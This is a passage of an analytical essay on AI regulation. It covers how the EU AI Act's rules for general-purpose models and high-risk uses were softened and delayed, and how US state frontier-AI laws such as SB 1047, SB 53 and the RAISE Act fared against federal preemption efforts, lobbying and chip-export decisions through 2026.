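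By most of Callander's measures of political power, Mistral was weak. It had few employees and little money compared with its rivals, and its offices were in one city. But it had an excellent message, because it could present itself as Europe's chance to avoid depending on American technology. A promising start-up can make this case better than a large, successful company. Suppose complying with the rules cost every developer €5 million a year (an invented figure). That would be nearly 5 percent of all the money Mistral had raised by November 2023, but about a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2023.

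This argument justifies lighter rules only for small developers, but the three governments proposed self-regulation for all developers, which would have benefited OpenAI, Google and Microsoft the most.

### The compromise

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It kept two tiers:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
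| Every developer | Show and reduce foreseeable risks; summarise copyrighted training material | Publish a model card | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content |
| Developers of the most powerful models | The same | The same | Also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft |
| Enforcement | Law | Codes of conduct, with leniency over sanctions | Law, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |

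The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), upper-tier developers must address large-scale risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Developers of openly released models below the threshold are exempt from some documentation duties. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that Macron had lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

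Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for the large technology companies, because it removed most of the duties that Parliament had wanted for all foundation models. The group counted only GPT-4 above the threshold in March 2024, although Google's largest Gemini model had probably crossed it as well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said it had improved because of a lot of work "on the finish line".

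The compromise has become stricter with time, because the threshold is fixed while computing power gets cheaper. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. Few companies could train at that scale in 2023, but in 2026 investors gave even second-rank developers far more than that. As the industry grows, more of its models come under the stricter rules unless the Commission uses its power to change the threshold, whereas Callander expects a growing industry to escape regulation.

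### What became of the two companies

In February 2024, about two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case.

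There is little evidence that Mistral was a front for Microsoft. Microsoft's investment equaled about 3 percent of the roughly €490 million Mistral had already raised, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. The partnership was stronger evidence against the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent of American companies.

Aleph Alpha largely stopped competing to build leading language models within a year. In September 2024 Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company turned to helping customers use AI models, including other developers' models.

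Mistral did much better. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It sells to large European companies such as Airbus and BMW, and its pitch to governments became easier to make in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Microsoft, whose servers Mistral had used, agreed in July 2026 to buy capacity in Mistral's data centres, according to Realtid's *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in* (2026). The governments' hopes had some basis, but Mistral is still far from being Europe's OpenAI. Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet* puts its expected annual recurring revenue at just over $1 billion, about 1 percent of Anthropic's run rate.

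### The code of practice and its signatories

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that shows developers how to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier. The code resembles the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, except that developers who ignore it still have to obey the law.

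Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

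Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that mainly American companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code and had structural advantages from early in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. OpenAI and Google may therefore have signed the code because they accept regulation or because they helped make it acceptable to themselves.

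The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model developers only on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. Later in August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking some leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, said in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone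 for years.

### The new timetable

The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them six days beforehand. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 in a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed delays instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

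| Obligation | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots identify themselves; deepfakes carry labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
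| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The amendments also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into separate machinery rules, and relaxed a duty to train staff in using AI. But they gave the AI Office powers to inspect the premises of companies that build applications on their own models, and to fine them daily until they comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the Act, calls it misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the law.

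Supporters of delay argued that Europe was already behind and should not burden its companies further. In 2023, 150 European companies had warned in an open letter, which Cédric O helped organise, that the Act would open a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk rules and the rules for models. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives a practical reason for delay, which is that late technical standards and slow member states would have meant companies had to comply before they had been told how.

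The most direct objection to the delay is that people rejected by an AI system for a job or a loan go without the Act's protection for another 16 months. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups attacked the wider package as a rollback of digital rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities voiced concern about postponing core protections and asked lawmakers to keep any delay as short as possible.

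Delaying the Act's high-risk rules could also exempt more products from them. A high-risk system that is on sale before the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company may keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but others have no deadline. If the number of high-risk systems on sale doubled every year, a 16-month delay would multiply the number exempt at the start by about 2.5. Frequent redesigns would reduce that number, so the exemption matters most for products that rarely change.

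### Other explanations

The EU softened the Act twice, for models in December 2023 and for high-risk uses in July 2026, possibly for different reasons.

Most likely, American companies supplied much of the argument against the proposed tiers in 2023, and European start-ups gave governments a reason to adopt it as their own. Microsoft and OpenAI had argued for regulating applications rather than technology well before the German government did, and Google opposed the proposed top tier in October. American companies also had far more resources than the start-ups. Meta, for example, sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. But the tiers survived months of this lobbying, and the negotiations broke down only when France, Germany and Italy changed sides. France and Germany had national companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Italy fits this explanation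 less well, since it had no company as prominent as either.

The US government wanted weaker rules too. In August 2023 it suggested that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent, and the final Act does not require developers to hire outside experts. US influence is much harder to see in 2026. The Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, and after the EU announced a €890 million fine for Google under another law, the president said it was "robbing" American firms. Yet the rules that most affect American AI developers were not delayed, and the AI Office sent its first requests within weeks.

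The choice of which rules to postpone suggests that American AI developers were not the main cause of the 2026 delay. They would have gained most from postponing the duties for general-purpose models, but the EU instead postponed the rules for hiring tools, credit scoring and medical devices. Lobbying by the digital industry as a whole is still a possible cause. The industry's lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). But those totals cover lobbying on every digital law, and many of the companies that gained from the delay are European manufacturers and banks.

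Unfinished standards best explain which rules the EU delayed in 2026. The high-risk rules depended on standards that did not exist, while the model rules had a code that was ready on time, and the EU delayed only the high-risk rules. But the standards gap does not explain why the Commission flatly refused a pause in July 2025, when the standards were already late, and then proposed one four months later. Nor does it explain the lighter treatment of machinery or staff training. The standards bodies are also open to influence. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies can afford the staff to lead the drafting, and most campaign groups cannot.

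Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, may account for part of the change. In a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, he blamed heavy regulation, among other things, for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. The report came out in September 2024, too late to affect the 2023 compromise, but it shaped the Commission's later agenda. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, two months before the Commission proposed one. His report's influence is consistent with the explanation based on hope, since the report officially expressed the hope for European technology companies.

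The EU has now invested in one of the AI companies it hopes will succeed. The European Commission is the anchor investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's latest funding round, according to Realtid. The Commission also enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, including Mistral. Its AI Office may treat Mistral exactly as it treats OpenAI, but a large fine on Mistral would now reduce the value of the Commission's investment.

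## US state AI laws and the attempts to override them, 2024–2026

European governments weakened their rules to help companies that might one day succeed, but the American companies had already succeeded. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the states wrote most of the rules. From 2025, the industry mainly asked Washington for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump supported preemption and his party controlled Congress, but the companies still did not have it by December 2026.

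### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. He suggested a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety" while letting people enjoy the technology's benefits.

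In March 2025, when the White House invited ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a federal partnership that companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies would share what they knew about risks and capabilities, and the government would protect them from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules and counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

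Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for the first time in two years. He told a largely friendly committee that poorly designed regulation must not slow American AI, according to Fortune (2025). He also said it would be disastrous to require government approval before a release, which is roughly what licensing does.

Other companies made similar requests. Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". It also objected to making developers responsible for what customers do with their models, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*. IBM wanted the administration to work with Congress on preemption, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). NetChoice (2025), a trade association for large internet companies, wrote that 50 different sets of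 AI laws would create "impossible compliance burdens". Anthropic did not make such a request, and in June 2025 Dario Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

OpenAI had always preferred federal rules to state ones, but by 2025 it had moved from favouring a compulsory licence to favouring a voluntary partnership. One possible reason is that it was earning far more by then and had more to lose from delays.

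In 2023 senators were looking for ways to regulate AI, and a licensing system would have burdened OpenAI less than a start-up. By 2025 the new administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and the companies could ask for more. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta justified their requests by the rise of DeepSeek, although they had lobbied for the same policies before DeepSeek was well known. Sales probably made OpenAI more eager to avoid binding rules, and the change of government made it safe to say so publicly.

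### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse
- be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled
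- write and follow a safety protocol, including tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown

The developer could not then release the model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

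Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state attorney general and protect whistleblowers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

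California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were close together in 2024. On the earlier assumptions about an H100's useful speed and a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. But chips give about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, so the same training run would cost about $108 million after one year and $83 million after two. A model of the same size would then no longer be covered. Unlike the EU's threshold, California's would therefore have applied only to companies that kept spending on a large scale.

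### Who supported and opposed it

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and former US House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in 2024, replied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

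Developers of openly released models objected that they could not switch off copies other people had downloaded. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. They also made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) responsible for the result if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer's duties still covered modified copies, which mattered most to Meta because it gave its models away.

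Supporters of California's SB 1047 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes and got several. Legislators replaced a planned new regulator with a small board and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic and xAI both sold chatbots, so having a product to sell does not by itself explain why other companies opposed the bill.

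The California Assembly voted 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 to pass the AI safety bill, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### Why Newsom vetoed it

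Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it sorted models by size instead of by danger. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would hold large models to strict standards even for the most basic functions, whether or not anyone used them for risky decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

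Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. Wiener responded that the veto of SB 1047 left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

The two halves of Newsom's argument are hard to reconcile. If the bill was too narrow because it missed dangerous small models, the remedy was to add them, and signing it would have been a start. The commentator thezvi objected to the other half, which favored regulating how AI is used. He argued that states must ensure developers build powerful systems safely, because rules about permitted uses cannot be enforced on every user, let alone on the systems themselves.

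Newsom also made a commercial argument in the message. He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that strict requirements could burden those companies in a global race. The industry's success plainly mattered to him, but it is hard to tell how much, because a governor who wanted to protect local companies and one who thought the bill was badly designed would write much the same message.

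His next decision helps to answer this.

### The laws that passed

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
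| Heaviest duties fall on | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
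| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

SB 53 still selects models by computing power, the method Newsom had criticised. Like SB 1047, it does not consider how a model is used. The threshold therefore cannot have been the decisive objection, or at least it stopped being one. The duties changed from SB 1047's ban on releasing certain models to SB 53's requirement that companies publish their plans and follow them.

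New York made the same compromise with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. California legislators had also dropped a plan to require outside audits starting in 2030.

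After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency rules, which gave him the evidence he had asked for. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI and Meta opposed it less strongly than they had opposed its predecessor, which suggests they found the narrower bill acceptable.

Requiring AI developers to keep their published promises has some value, especially when employees who report violations are protected. But developers write those promises themselves, and SB 53 lets them change their plans if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. At an annual run rate of almost $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

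### The moratorium and the executive order

While California was debating SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put this moratorium into a large tax and spending bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

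The Senate vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter moratorium collapsed. The result does show that supporters could not find 50 votes in a Senate with 53 Republicans. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their own laws, particularly those that protect children and performers. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in December.

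Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

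An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said so within days of the administration's order, and OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its 2025 proposals that preemption would require an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two other routes the administration has tried. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that existing federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

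### Pressure on single states

The administration had more effect on state legislators than on the law. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with extra protection for children who use chatbots. A House committee passed it with no votes against. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable" bill, and the bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many things affect local races, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

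Colorado retreated furthest. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required the companies that build and use these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

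The lawsuits probably sped this up, but they did not start it. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and legislators had postponed it in 2025. The law was also unpopular with ordinary employers and lenders, who have offices and staff in every district.

The EU's rules for hiring and credit systems were weakened in much the same way. In both places, the weakened rules applied to thousands of businesses. Rules for frontier developers affect only a handful of companies, which by Callander's measures have money but little other political power.

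The industry also lost at least one of these contests outright. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut bill at its committee hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but still let them regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months.

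The bipartisan Obernolte-Trahan bill, which proposed a three-year preemption of state AI laws, drew wide opposition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court against laws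 it was not supposed to affect.

The two authors split the draft into smaller bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that as one bill it would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with a narrower form of preemption. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it gets stricter as a company grows:

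| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety plan; pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously |

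Anthropic and OpenAI would both be in the top tier. This design gives companies extra duties as they succeed commercially, so a company cannot outgrow the law, as Callander feared an industry would.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists powers that go beyond anything in SB 53. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days at a time. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. Outside assessors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The bill text (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) also covers internal use, so it would apply to accidents such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In these respects the federal bill is closer to SB 1047, and even to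 the licences that Altman suggested in 2023, than to the state laws it would replace.

One definition in it could favour popular products, because outside assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A model with few users and benefits worth $50 million would fail the test, while an equally dangerous one with a billion users and benefits worth $50 billion would pass. Wide use may also increase the danger, but not necessarily in proportion.

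In exchange, the July version would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary said this was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and laws protecting minors. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the result as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Some supporters were uneasy, including one quoted by Capitol Releases who wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

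### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a new outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving in place those that protect people better. Under the July bill, no state could require more than the federal law in those three areas.

Suppose federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, while one state gave them three days and another gave them 30 (all invented figures). A federal ceiling would give every company 15 days everywhere. A floor would override the 30-day rule but leave the three-day rule in force. A company that serves the whole country would then probably report everything within three days, so the strictest state would in effect set the national rule, and the industry would get little of what it wanted.

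A federal floor also requires courts to make difficult comparisons. If a state law requires faster incident reports than the federal law but covers fewer kinds of incident, it isn't obvious which law protects people better.

The timing suggests that Trahan changed the bill because Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress sixteen days earlier, which meant she would need fewer Republican votes from January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models. Trump could veto the bill, and neither the floor nor the tougher duties will become law soon without some Republican support.

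At a meeting on 1 December, the two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim and that companies wanted one consistent standard. Butler said Congress could set such a standard by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety with the states. He objected most to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

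### What differing state laws cost

In November 2025 the CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

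A rough calculation shows how strong those assumptions are. Federal taxes take about 17 percent of US economic output, so $561 billion of extra tax requires about $3.3 trillion of extra output. Total output over those ten years should be around $380 trillion. State AI laws would therefore have to make the economy almost 1 percent smaller, on average, for a decade. That could happen only if AI adds a great deal to output and state laws prevent a large part of that gain.

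Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Advocates of overriding state laws more often cite the number of bills, as OpenAI did with its count of 781, but a failed bill costs a company little beyond the expense of tracking it. Many of the 131 laws would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act, which does not override most state rules on how people and businesses use AI.

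Schruers notes that some states require websites to check users' ages while others limit the personal data that websites may collect to do so. He also notes that states may define AI products differently. A small business has no legal department to sort out these differences, so it might stop serving a state whose rules are hard to follow.

These are real costs, but they come mostly from laws about using AI, such as Colorado's. Frontier safety laws exempt small businesses, and a company can send New York the same safety plan it wrote for California. The cost argument is therefore stronger for laws about using AI, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place, than for the frontier safety laws it was written to replace.

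Delay also hurts the industry because each state law that passes gains officials, supporters and companies that have already paid to comply with it, which makes it harder to override. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

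### Lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress and federal agencies have to report what they spend every quarter. Their disclosures show how quickly the AI developers arrived in Washington:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | about $3 million |

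OpenAI's lobbying spending grew more than elevenfold in two years, to $3 million, about as fast as its annualised revenue. The $3 million was about 0.02 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, and OpenAI could have afforded it in 2023. Commercial success contributed to the growth in lobbying more by increasing how much the company had at stake, and how many officials had proposals that affected it, than by giving it more money to spend.

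The records don't break down a company's spending by bill. Meta would have spent most of its total even without AI, because it also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety. The figures leave out lobbying in state capitals, the dues that companies pay to groups such as NetChoice and the CCIA, and the much larger sums that went to super PACs. They also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium in 2025, spent about as much as OpenAI that year.

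This spending did not achieve preemption. It may have led to the removal of audits and release bans from the state laws, though the governors had their own reasons for wanting them removed.

### Competition with China and the sale of chips

The companies' most effective argument in Washington has been competition with China. OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over Chinese developers "is not wide and is narrowing". It added that state laws burden only American companies, because they are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a Bloomberg Government commentary, likewise treated preemption as a question of national security and economic dominance.

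The point about enforcement is fair, but Chinese developers also face rules, including a duty to register public chatbots with the government before release. The effect of a law on the American lead also depends on what it requires. If American developers were six months ahead and a testing rule added four weeks to every release (both figures are invented), the lead would shrink once, to about five months, and then stay there. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require documents but impose no waiting period, so they have almost no effect on the American lead. The argument would be stronger against a pause or a strict licensing system.

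The administration did not apply the argument consistently. In December 2025, the same month Trump signed the order against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each chip equals one H100, that is about 4 percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A developer short of chips would gain far more from buying them than from a rival having to publish a safety plan.

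Nvidia earns money from selling chips to anyone, but AI developers would rather their Chinese competitors had fewer. OpenAI's 2025 proposals would have kept China out of the market for American AI altogether, and Anthropic has long argued for strict limits on chip exports.

Nvidia got its permission because it needed only the administration to agree. Access to the president helps much less with preempting state AI laws, which requires majorities in both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate, where every member answers to a governor and a state legislature.

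Permission that depends on one administration is also easy to lose. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November 2026, a scandal over Huang's ties to a former executive of an Nvidia customer brought new scrutiny to the sales. US intelligence officials suspected the former executive of working for China. Members of both parties revived several bills to restrict the sales. The most far-reaching, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, to which Republican leaders had failed to add preemption a year before.

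## American opinion as AI use grew, 2023–2026

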